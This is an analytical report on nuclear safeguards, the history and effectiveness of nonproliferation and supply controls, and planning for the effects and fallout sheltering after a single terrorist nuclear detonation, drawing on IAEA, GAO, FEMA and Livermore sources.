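The IAEA used to calculate the smallest loss it could expect to detect by multiplying the plant's throughput by the relative error and by 3.29. This gave inspectors a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of that size, with a 5 percent false alarm rate. In the example, that loss is 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Counting the material monthly would reduce it to about 22 kg. But some errors always run in the same direction and add up from month to month, so someone who took a little each time might still escape notice.

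These figures are close to those for the Rokkasho plant in Japan, whose designers planned for about eight tons of plutonium a year. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, even the best instruments could not distinguish the loss of one significant quantity from measurement error. The safeguards plan therefore added cameras, seals and equipment for inspectors to check that the plant is running as its operator declares.

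In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of plutonium fuel, describes how slowly operators have resolved real discrepancies in their plutonium accounts. By 1994 a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan had 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, much of it apparently powder stuck inside equipment. The operator spent $100 million and more than two years getting the figure below 10 kg. At the Thorp plant in Britain, a pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Accounting staff noticed the loss before any safety alarm went off, but by then the pipe had been leaking for eight months. Neither loss was a theft, but delays this long could give a thief months to get away.

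### Atoms for Peace and the treaty's bargain

The United States first tried to protect its nuclear monopoly through secrecy, and a 1946 law stopped it from sharing nuclear technology even with Britain. By the end of 1953, both Britain and the Soviet Union had tested bombs. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program offered other countries civilian technology if they promised to use it peacefully and accepted inspections. This gave the United States some control over reactors that countries might otherwise have built alone or bought elsewhere.

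It also trained foreign nuclear scientists and put research reactors in dozens of countries, and many of those reactors eventually used highly enriched uranium. Some of that uranium has been hard to track. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), identified 11 foreign sites with more than 3,500 kg of American highly enriched uranium where no American team had checked security for over 20 years.

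Early inspections covered only the items named in each agreement, so a country could build an uninspected plant next to an inspected one. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, closed this gap for members without nuclear weapons, which promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

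The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection, so a state can lawfully overcome the main obstacle to a bomb. Members may also take material out of safeguards for some military uses, such as submarine reactors. Any member can withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The IAEA inspects only particular items in those three countries and selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

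### Looking for hidden plants

For two decades inspectors mainly checked the sites that governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a secret enrichment program. The IAEA began to ask whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted a model Additional Protocol. States that accept the protocol agree to report more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mining, and to give inspectors access to more places. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and have a laboratory analyze single particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across, which may reveal undeclared work.

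The protocol makes a secret program riskier, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. A small centrifuge plant uses little electricity and can look like any other industrial building. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol would not ensure that the agency found every undeclared activity.

### Supplier controls after India's test

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India described the test as a peaceful explosion. A committee of treaty members led by the Swiss official Claude Zangger had been drawing up a list since 1971 of goods they would export only under safeguards. After the Indian test, the main exporters, including France, which had not joined the treaty, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, published in 1978,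 call for special restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. They now also cover dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses but could help make a bomb.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's export guidelines make it hard to buy a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant. A government has to seek the parts separately, which takes longer and may attract attention. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and they don't cover sellers outside the group. In 2008 the group also exempted India from its main condition, which requires buyers to accept international safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a European enrichment project in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A factory in Malaysia made some of the parts.

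### Guards and locks

Safeguards are meant to catch governments that divert nuclear material. The IAEA has no formal authority to protect material from thieves, and each state guards its own. Kikuchi (2017), in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*, traces this division to the early years of nonproliferation. A 1980 convention required members to protect civilian material in international transport. An amendment extended this requirement to domestic use and storage, but it took effect only in 2016.

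The IAEA's more detailed security guidelines are voluntary for states. GAO reports that when American teams visited foreign sites holding American nuclear material between 1994 and 2010, the sites met the guidelines only about half the time. Fences and guards work best against outsiders. An employee with access might remove small amounts over several months, and the measurement errors at a large plant would help hide the loss. This kind of theft matters most with terrorists, who may need material for only one bomb.

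### Removing material

The surest way to prevent theft from a site is to remove the material. When the Soviet Union collapsed, its weapons and material were spread across several new countries that could barely pay their guards. In 1991 senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to help pay for securing and dismantling the arsenal. In 1994 American teams flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, and by the end of 1996 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent their inherited warheads to Russia. The United States also paid for better security at Russian sites, but this depended on Russia's consent, and Russia ended most of the cooperation in 2014.

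Reactor conversion addresses the highly enriched uranium that civilian programs had spread. Since 1978 the United States has helped operators of research reactors switch to low-enriched fuel, which cannot be used in a weapon without further enrichment. Western countries have built only one new civilian research reactor above one megawatt that uses highly enriched fuel, in Germany, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2017). Some high-performance reactors have had to wait for suitable replacement fuel.

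The purchase of Russian uranium eliminated far more material than any of these programs. Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested it in 1991, and the two governments signed an agreement in 1993. Russia diluted 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from its weapons and sold the result to the United States as reactor fuel. *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2013) notes that both countries could monitor the process. The last delivery reached Baltimore in December 2013. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Caitlin Hayden* (2013) put the total at 20,000 warheads' worth. Russia had good reason to take part because it needed the money and the fuel had commercial value. But it kept more than 600 tons of highly enriched uranium, enough for a very large arsenal.

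### Keeping material from terrorists after 2001

The attacks of September 11, 2001 made theft by terrorists a more urgent concern. In April 2004, two months after Khan admitted to his sales, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)*. It forbids all states, including those that never joined the nonproliferation treaty, to help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. As UNODA's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains, states must also pass and enforce laws to keep such groups from getting these weapons. Enforcement depends on each government, and the committee that follows their progress has no inspectors.

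The United States started the Global Threat Reduction Initiative in 2004 to bring its removal and conversion programs together. One of the initiative's largest projects secured 10 tons of highly enriched uranium and 3 tons of plutonium from a reactor in Kazakhstan. The material stayed in the country under better protection. Oak Ridge Today's *NNSA marks 10th anniversary of Global Threat Reduction Initiative* (2014) describes it as more than enough for 775 weapons. That number is apparently the total of significant quantities: 400 of uranium at 25 kg each and 375 of plutonium at 8 kg each.

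In April 2009 President Obama set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. GAO compared the Energy Department's targets with its results through December 2013.

| Activity | Target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly enriched uranium and plutonium removed or disposed of | 1,201 kg | More than 1,600 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium diluted | 2,700 kg | About 4,900 kg |
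| Buildings with improved security | 43 | 32 |
| Foreign reactors converted or shut down | 34 | 23 |

The department did better at moving and diluting material than at changing how foreign sites worked. Officials blamed technical delays and political obstacles, including a lack of access to key sites.

Obama also started a series of summits on nuclear security, held in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. They gave governments a deadline for announcing removals of nuclear material and ratifying agreements. However, they dealt only with civilian material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. Russia stayed away from the last summit, and no regular meeting of leaders replaced the series.

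In spring 2026 the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration removed the last 13.5 kg of enriched uranium from Venezuela, where it had been kept at a reactor whose research ended in 1991. NNSA (2026) reports that the agency and its predecessors have removed, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 7,350 kg of highly enriched uranium and plutonium since 1996. The purchase of 500 tons from Russia was nearly 70 times as large, but weight is a poor measure of the benefit. Russia remained a nuclear power after the sale, whereas the removal from Venezuela left no enriched uranium there for thieves to steal.

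### How much material is left

The world had about 1,810 metric tons of weapon-usable material at the start of 2025, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026).

| | Highly enriched uranium | Separated plutonium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 1,240 tons | 570 tons |
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 tons | 140 tons |
| Not available for weapons | 140 tons | 430 tons |
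| Under international safeguards or monitoring | About 8 tons | 165 tons |

Inspectors therefore watch less than 1 percent of the highly enriched uranium and under a third of the plutonium. The plutonium figure is probably too high, because it includes 15 tons in Russia that the United States has a right to monitor but probably no longer inspects. The treaty requires safeguards in states without nuclear weapons, and they cover all the separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the panel counts there. They were never intended to take material away from states that already had bombs.

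Most of the plutonium outside weapons programs comes from civilian reprocessing. Britain stores 140.9 tons, of which Japan owns nearly 22, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). Russia's civilian stock grew by 1.2 tons in 2024, and China has not reported its own since 2016.

Efforts to reduce the military stocks have stalled. India and Pakistan are still producing material for weapons, and Israel probably is too. The United States ended its program to dilute and bury surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered the material to industry. That October, Russia formally left the agreement on disposing of surplus weapons plutonium. France has said it will make any new warheads it needs from material it recovered when it reduced its arsenal in the 1990s.

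## How much of the slow spread of nuclear weapons is due to denial?

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them then, and nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban and had reason to choose a high number, so the gap between his warning and the outcome is a poor measure of what any policy achieved.

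The record of countries that tried is more useful. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons program. Ten acquired weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up. Summaries of the paper differ on whether 16 or 17 countries launched programs, so 14 or 15 stopped before launching one and only six or seven stopped afterward. About three in five of the countries that launched programs got the bomb. If denial did much to slow the spread, it must have been mostly by discouraging governments before they launched programs, or by delaying the ones that went ahead.

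### Fewer new nuclear states after 1974

Eliza Gheorghe, a political scientist at Bilkent University in Turkey, makes a strong case for supply controls in *Proliferation and the logic of the nuclear market* (2019). She argues that nuclear weapons spread when many countries compete to sell nuclear technology. Buyers can then refuse a seller who insists on inspections and go to another, so sellers offer better equipment on looser terms to avoid losing the contract. Only great powers can stop this, and they do it best when one of them dominates or when they get along.

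| Period | Great powers | Market for nuclear technology | New nuclear states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1945–1974 | Two, in bitter rivalry | Competitive | 7 |
| 1975–1990 | Two, on better terms | Regulated | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | Tightly controlled | 1 |

By Gheorghe's count, nuclear trade helped eight of the ten countries that built bombs, all except the United States and Britain. Blocking that trade makes a weapons program slower, more expensive and easier to detect.

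Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* also suggests that supply matters. Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them, even when the help was as harmless-seeming as training scientists. Part of this correlation may exist because governments already considering a bomb have a reason to ask for civilian help.

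The dates in the table fit several explanations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the main exporters began to coordinate after India's test in 1974, and Congress started writing nuclear sanctions into law in 1976. Gheorghe also does not examine why governments want the bomb, so her evidence shows that denial made it harder to get, but not how many governments would have wanted one.

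### Kemp's case against relying on technology controls

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, which separates uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) argues that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or any material that export controls could block, and that a secret plant would be very hard to detect. If so, restricting technology will not be enough, and governments will have to address the reasons states want weapons.

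Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, studied the history of 21 centrifuge programs. MIT News' *3 Questions* reports that he and his colleagues interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries managed with minimal resources. Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of 20 built enrichment facilities without outside help.

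American officials had worried about this much earlier. In 1954 the occupation authorities in West Germany stopped Brazil from buying centrifuges there, according to the National Security Archive. A later Union Carbide study for the Atomic Energy Commission, included in the Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a plant for a few weapons, but would need foreign help to do it quickly.

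The political scientist Matthew Kroenig and the physicist David Albright had taken a different view at an event held by the Carnegie Endowment (2010). They stressed that countries seeking the bomb usually get help from other states, companies or smugglers. This is compatible with much of what Kemp found. Italy and Sweden built centrifuges by themselves but never built bombs, while Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all used foreign centrifuge technology. A determined government may be able to do without help but still prefer to have it because it saves years.

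Kemp would keep some controls because they make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges or take other routes to a bomb. They also further hinder governments that cannot run a research program well. He names Libya and possibly Iraq as examples.

Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, largely agrees with Kemp and gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty more of the credit. He counts nine treaty members known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work, and says all but Iraq and Syria gave it up well short of a weapon. He does not list North Korea as an exception, although it was a member when it began its secret work.

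Kemp's evidence makes a convincing case that export controls cannot keep enrichment out of reach. It is less conclusive about poor countries, since Italy and Sweden were already rich and industrialized. Most importantly, most countries able to enrich uranium have not built a bomb, so something other than a lack of technology must have held them back.

### Alliances, sanctions and changes of mind

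American protection was one reason nuclear weapons spread slowly. Bleek and Eric Lorber found that a nuclear ally's guarantee reduces a country's incentive to build its own weapons, according to Gartzke and Kroenig's introduction to a collection of statistical studies. The United States could also threaten to withdraw its protection. In the mid-1970s it pressed South Korea not to buy a French reprocessing plant and France not to sell it, and South Korea gave up the plant in 1976. Denial and alliance politics both contributed, and there is no good way to tell how much each did.

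Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thinks American pressure kept China's first nuclear test in 1964 from leading one country after another to build a bomb. The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) quotes his view that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia began moving toward a bomb after the test, and that the United States helped stop all but India.

Miller thinks sanctions have a poor reputation because people look only at the countries that were sanctioned. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to stop programs already under way but have deterred other countries from starting. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb, and eight drop the idea because they depend on American trade and aid. The other two, which depend on neither, go ahead and get the bomb despite American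 sanctions. Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed would give a success rate of zero, even though the threat of sanctions deterred eight of the ten governments.

Miller's argument is plausible but hard to confirm, because a government that gives up the idea of nuclear weapons early leaves little evidence of why. Using data on countries from 1945 to 2012, Petrovics (2018) finds in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation* that the most common coercive tactics are more likely to encourage proliferation than to reverse it, largely because they make the target feel less safe. This finding mostly concerns countries that already have programs, where Miller also thinks sanctions fail. Miller (2019) adds that a government that makes a deal must get prompt relief from sanctions, and the relief must be worth having.

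Some governments stopped because of changes at home. Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear plants to each other's inspectors after their generals gave up power. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, as the Cold War and apartheid were ending. Many other countries never seriously considered a bomb. The evidence suggests that denial explains why some programs took so long, but that American influence and a lack of desire for the bomb explain more of why so few countries have one.

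### India, Pakistan and the Khan network

India obtained its reactor and training before strict supply controls existed, so the rules that exporters adopted after its 1974 test came too late to stop it. India tested several more bombs in 1998.

Pakistan began later and met more resistance. A. Q. Khan began working in 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that made the parts. Pakistan then bought many of these parts separately, often from European companies whose governments did not yet restrict their export. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but resumed it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, because it needed Pakistan to help arm the Afghan resistance. The United States cut off aid again in 1990, after the Soviet army had left. By then Pakistan could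 build a bomb, and it tested several in 1998.

Khan later turned his purchasing network into a sales business. Iran, one of his customers, kept its program secret for more than 15 years, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008). In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its program that December. It had bought centrifuges, parts and a bomb design, but had never got an enrichment plant working.

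### Iraq, North Korea and the use of force

In June 1981 Israel bombed a reactor that Iraq had bought from France. Iraq then put more effort into secret enrichment. One method used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines designed for the Manhattan Project, which export controls had mostly ignored because they seemed obsolete. Iraq also got centrifuge help from German engineers. It still didn't have enough material for a bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, and UN inspectors destroyed the program after the war. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, claiming wrongly that it had revived its weapons programs. The inspections and sanctions of the 1990s had worked better than Washington believed.

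In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret with North Korean help. Both of Jenkins's exceptions were therefore countries where others had used force.

Force was a much worse option against North Korea. President Clinton considered bombing its plutonium reactor in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have killed many people in Seoul. The United States instead offered fuel oil and two power reactors, and North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years. The deal collapsed after American officials accused the North Koreans of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

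In *From Crisis to Opportunity*, Millar, Lopez and colleagues (2020) credit nonproliferation policy with limited success when it included economic and political incentives. After nearly thirty years of sanctions, North Korea was still making highly enriched uranium. By 2018, most nuclear experts thought it was too late to talk the country out of its weapons, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable.

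Iran has faced almost every form of denial, including export controls, sabotage, sanctions and assassinations of its scientists. It still had about 19,000 centrifuges when it negotiated with the United States and other powers in 2014. Under the 2015 deal, it kept about 5,000 of them enriching uranium and shipped out most of its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that it would then need a year to produce enough material for a bomb, instead of two or three months. President Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions, though inspectors had found Iran in compliance. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

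By June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent and had already done nearly all the work of reaching weapon grade. Natural uranium has about 138 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 60 percent has only two for every three. Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and they attacked Iran again in 2026. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, March 2026* (2026) collects reports that the IAEA believed just over 200 kg was underground at Isfahan, enough for about five warheads after further enrichment. Trump was considering sending special forces to seize this uranium, and officials feared that Iran had moved some of it. The bombing damaged plants that had taken decades to build, but it also left inspectors less sure where the uranium was.

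### The 2026 review conference and worried allies

The attacks on Iran dominated the treaty's review conference in New York, which ended on May 22, 2026 without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on sites under IAEA safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, then proposed an agreement on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

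It was the third review conference in a row to fail, after those of 2015 and 2022. Viet called the result "disastrous for this regime". The treaty remains in force, and the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) lists 191 members. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) finds that governments still voice strong support for the treaty but do little to carry out their promises. A second member leaving to build a bomb would be a more serious sign of trouble.

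The next countries to seek nuclear weapons may be American allies. In polls, most South Koreans regularly say they want their country to have its own. In 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might acquire them if the threat from the North grew, and three months later the United States gave his government a larger role in nuclear planning. In November 2025 the United States agreed to support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, which it had resisted for decades.

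In March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that his country should look at options involving nuclear weapons, and President Macron offered to discuss extending French nuclear protection to European allies. Doubts about American protection underlie debates about sharing an ally's weapons as well as debates about building new ones. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argued that American nonproliferation policy was losing its effect because of a less favorable balance of power, polarization at home and reduced American legitimacy. If they are right, technical barriers will matter more, but South Korea already has most of the skills it would need to build a weapon.

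### What the absence of nuclear terrorism shows

No terrorist group is known to have set off a nuclear explosion. Alliances and trade sanctions have little influence on such groups, so their failure might look like good evidence that controlling nuclear material works.

The IAEA's records give some idea of what thieves and smugglers have had to sell. Governments reported 4,626 incidents of nuclear or other radioactive material outside proper control between 1993 and 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Of these incidents, 359 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, and the intent was unclear in another quarter. Only 14 percent involved nuclear material. Most of the rest involved items such as medical and industrial radiation sources, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

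Most seizures of weapon-usable material have involved grams. The last seizure of kilograms was in 1994, when Czech police found 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium in Prague, about a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity. But thefts continue, and Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports 730 thefts and attempted thefts of radioactive material since 1993. These figures cover only what governments noticed and chose to report, and nobody knows how many sales succeeded.

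A run of years without an attack is weak evidence of how well a particular control works. Suppose the chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion was 2 percent a year without some control and 0.5 percent with it. The probability of no attack in the 33 years from 1993 to 2025 would be 51 percent (0.98³³) without the control and 85 percent with it. The control would have cut the annual risk by three-quarters but made a record of no attacks only 1.7 times as likely. Even if the risk were 5 percent a year, the chance of no attack over the same period would be 18 percent.

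The peaceful record also has other possible explanations. Few groups have wanted a nuclear weapon, and building one takes rare skills even with fissile material. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo looked into mining uranium in Australia in 1993 but used nerve gas in its attacks on Matsumoto and Tokyo. This suggests that the difficulty of getting a nuclear weapon mattered, but it is only one group. The physical argument for controlling fissile material is much stronger than the statistical one, because even a skilled group cannot make a nuclear explosion without that material.

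### Why denial kept its political support

Denial required far fewer people to cooperate than shelters did. Governments had to regulate a few hundred sites and their suppliers, but ordinary citizens did not have to dig shelters, store food or think about their own deaths.

It was also cheap for the public. In the early 2020s the IAEA's regular safeguards budget was about €150 million a year worldwide, less than Switzerland's long-run average spending on shelter places. That figure excludes the costs of guarding sites and losing exports, and the far greater cost of wars against countries suspected of seeking the bomb, but voters rarely saw all of these as costs of a single policy.

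Failures of denial tended to strengthen support for it. India's test led to tighter export rules, the discovery of Iraq's secret program led to broader inspections, and Khan's sales led to a Security Council resolution. In each case governments could identify a gap and try to close it. Civil defense failures were harder to fix, because highway trenches were useless against fallout and anything better would have been far more expensive. Denial also produced results that officials could report in peacetime, such as uranium removed from a reactor.

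Above all, denial served the interests of the strongest states. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep their allies and neighbors from getting the bomb, and they drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. In 1977 the Soviet Union warned the United States that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and Western governments pressed South Africa to abandon it. An American shelter program offered the Soviet Union no comparable benefit and might have alarmed it.

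The nuclear powers could also support denial without giving up their own weapons. In 2026 the five recognized nuclear-weapon states criticized one another's arsenals in New York, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Their cooperation elsewhere is weakening. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States has not seriously tried to negotiate with Russia or China since then. Gheorghe warns in *Market of Doom* that rivalry among several great powers could revive competition between suppliers, and with it the conditions in which China, India and Israel got the bomb.

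## What can planning save after a single terrorist nuclear detonation?

In 1964, Pentagon analysts studied a hypothetical attack with 400 five-megaton bombs on American cities. A terrorist group would probably have a single bomb, with a yield of perhaps ten kilotons, so the 1964 scenario involved 200,000 times as much explosive power. One small bomb could destroy the center of a city, but most of its suburbs and the rest of the country would be intact. The cost-exchange problem also disappears, because a group with one bomb can't respond to better shelters by building more missiles.

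Planning for such an attack is a form of consequence management, the planning and response that reduce deaths and disruption after an attack. Congress took it up in 2007 because it was concerned that cities had little advice to give residents for the first minutes after an explosion. According to the National Academies, which advise the government on science, Congress directed the Department of Homeland Security to model explosions of 0.1, 1 and 10 kilotons in the urban areas at highest risk and to assess those areas' response plans.

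### The damage and radiation zones

FEMA's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* (2022), the third edition of the federal manual, divides the area around an explosion into three zones of blast damage and two of radiation. Rescuers can recognize the blast zones by the damage to buildings but need meters to find the radiation zones. The meters read in roentgens, and one roentgen of fallout radiation is about one rem. One of the two radiation zones, the "dangerous radiation zone", was called the "dangerous fallout zone" in earlier editions. The distances below are for a ten-kiloton detonation at ground level.

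| Zone | Extent | Conditions | Advice to rescuers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe damage | Out to half a mile | Few buildings standing, rubble up to 30 feet deep or more | Stay out until radiation falls |
| Moderate damage | Half a mile to 1 mile | Most wooden houses destroyed, fires, many serious injuries | Work here first |
| Light damage | 1 to 3 miles | Broken windows, mostly minor injuries | Treat the serious cases and clear roads |
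| Dangerous radiation | Perhaps 10 to 20 miles downwind at its largest | 10 rem an hour or more | Shelter, except for brief critical tasks |
| Hot zone | Up to hundreds of miles | 0.01 to 10 rem an hour | Work normally, but track the dose |

The severe damage zone covers less than one square mile, the moderate zone about 2.4 and the light zone about 25. Almost nobody in the severe zone would survive, except some people in subway tunnels, underground garages or other very strong structures. FEMA therefore wants rescuers to concentrate on the moderate zone, where many of the injured would live if they got prompt medical care. A bomb ten times as powerful would only move the outer edge of that zone from 1 mile to about 2¼ miles from the detonation.

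The radiation zones overlap the blast zones on the downwind side. The dangerous zone is largest in the first few hours and may shrink to a mile or two within a day. The hot zone keeps growing for about a day, and rain can create patches of it hundreds of miles away.

### Why the first advice is to get inside

FEMA's advice to the public is "Get Inside, Stay Inside, Stay Tuned." People should go to a basement or the middle of a large, heavy building and stay there for 12 to 24 hours unless officials tell them otherwise or a fire, collapse or medical emergency forces them out.

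The advice is based on how quickly fallout decays, giving off more than half its radiation in the first hour. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Key Planning Factors* (2011) estimates the radiation in a residential neighborhood of Washington, a mile and a half downwind of a hypothetical explosion. The outdoor dose rate falls from 1,444 rem an hour after 15 minutes to 299 after one hour, 15 after 12 hours and 7 after a day. Someone outdoors for the first 12 hours would receive well over 1,000 rem, a fatal dose. In a small brick house with a protection factor of 4, a day's dose would be about 280 rem, enough to make most people ill. It would be about 100 rem in a row house with a factor of 10, and less than 30 in the core of a large building with a factor of 40.

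The government does not need to build special shelters for this. Livermore calculates that the basement of an ordinary two-story house with vinyl siding has a protection factor of 22 to 46, at least twice OTA's 1979 figure for an average home basement. Upstairs, the factor is only 2 to 4. A car gives little protection.

People near the explosion may have only a few minutes before fallout arrives, while those 20 miles away may have 20 minutes or more. At first, nobody will know where the fallout is going. In the Washington example, winds near the ground carry the lower part of the cloud north, while faster winds higher up carry the upper part east. FEMA therefore advises everyone within 50 miles to take shelter at once, although much of that area will get no fallout. Once measurements show which areas are clean, officials can let people there leave shelter.

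### What the Washington model found

The Livermore scenario is a ten-kiloton ground-level explosion at 16th and K Streets, a few blocks north of the White House. The modelers used the weather at noon on February 14, 2009, and the population of a typical working day. They divided the inner area into squares 100 meters on a side and calculated the effects in each. Sandia National Laboratories then estimated how many people would be killed or injured by fallout radiation over four days, depending on what they did. The estimate excludes everyone in the severe and moderate damage zones.

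| What people do | Deaths and injuries from fallout |
| --- | --- |
| Stand outdoors for four days | 130,000 |
| Stay in poor shelter (protection factor 2) | 82,000 |
| Leave poor shelter after an hour by the city's standard routes | 63,000 |
| Leave poor shelter after an hour by the safest routes | 45,000 |
| Stay in adequate shelter (protection factor 10) | 8,000 |
| Stay in the best shelter nearby | 3,000 |

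Sheltering in the best nearby buildings would therefore prevent about 98 percent of the fallout casualties. This figure overstates what planning could achieve, because it compares shelter with everyone staying outside, which no population would do. Livermore calls the 130,000 an absolute worst case, for comparison only. At noon on a working day, most people are already indoors. Suppose that one person in ten would have stayed outside without advice, and that these people were spread evenly through the area. Persuading them to go into the best nearby shelter would prevent almost 13,000 deaths and injuries, a tenth of the reduction calculated from the worst case but still a very large benefit from a warning message.

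The result also depends on Washington's buildings. Brick row houses and large offices are common there, and many houses have basements. A city of wooden houses without basements would be closer to the second row of the table, with 82,000 casualties among people who followed instructions. The fallout pattern also varies with the wind, so planners can't prepare for just one. Livermore simulated the same explosion with the weather from the 14th of each month in 2009 and got 12 different patterns.

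### When leaving early helps

People in poor shelter benefit from leaving if they know where the fallout is, but people in adequate shelter usually fare worse if they leave in the first few hours. The modelers assumed that people would have to walk, at about two miles an hour, because wrecked cars and rubble would block the streets.

They compared three routes out of the Washington neighborhood, starting at its high school. The city's official evacuation route led into some of the heaviest fallout. Someone who set out along it 15 minutes after the explosion would receive 530 rem, probably a fatal dose. Leaving after one hour would cut that to 185 rem, and after two hours to less than 100. The shortest way out of the dangerous zone also led through high radiation. The safest route went northeast, through areas of decreasing fallout, but nobody could have identified it without radiation measurements.

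The best time to leave a shelter is the one that minimizes the total dose received in the shelter and on the road. Someone who left a row house with a protection factor of 10 after an hour, using the official route, would receive a total of 235 rem. Waiting about 14 hours would reduce that to 110 rem, the minimum for that shelter and route. In a house with a protection factor of 4, the best time was about five hours, and the total was still 240 rem. Someone in the high school, which had a protection factor of 40, would receive 200 rem by leaving after half an hour on the safest route and only 34 rem by waiting 12 hours.

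Across the whole region, leaving early with good information helped little when the shelter was adequate. If everyone had a protection factor of 10 and left after three hours by the best route, about 2,000 or 3,000 more people would escape death or injury than if they had stayed. With a factor of 2, the best routes would spare 37,000 more. People in poor shelter could also move to a better building nearby. A 12-minute walk to adequate shelter after one hour would reduce casualties by about a fifth.

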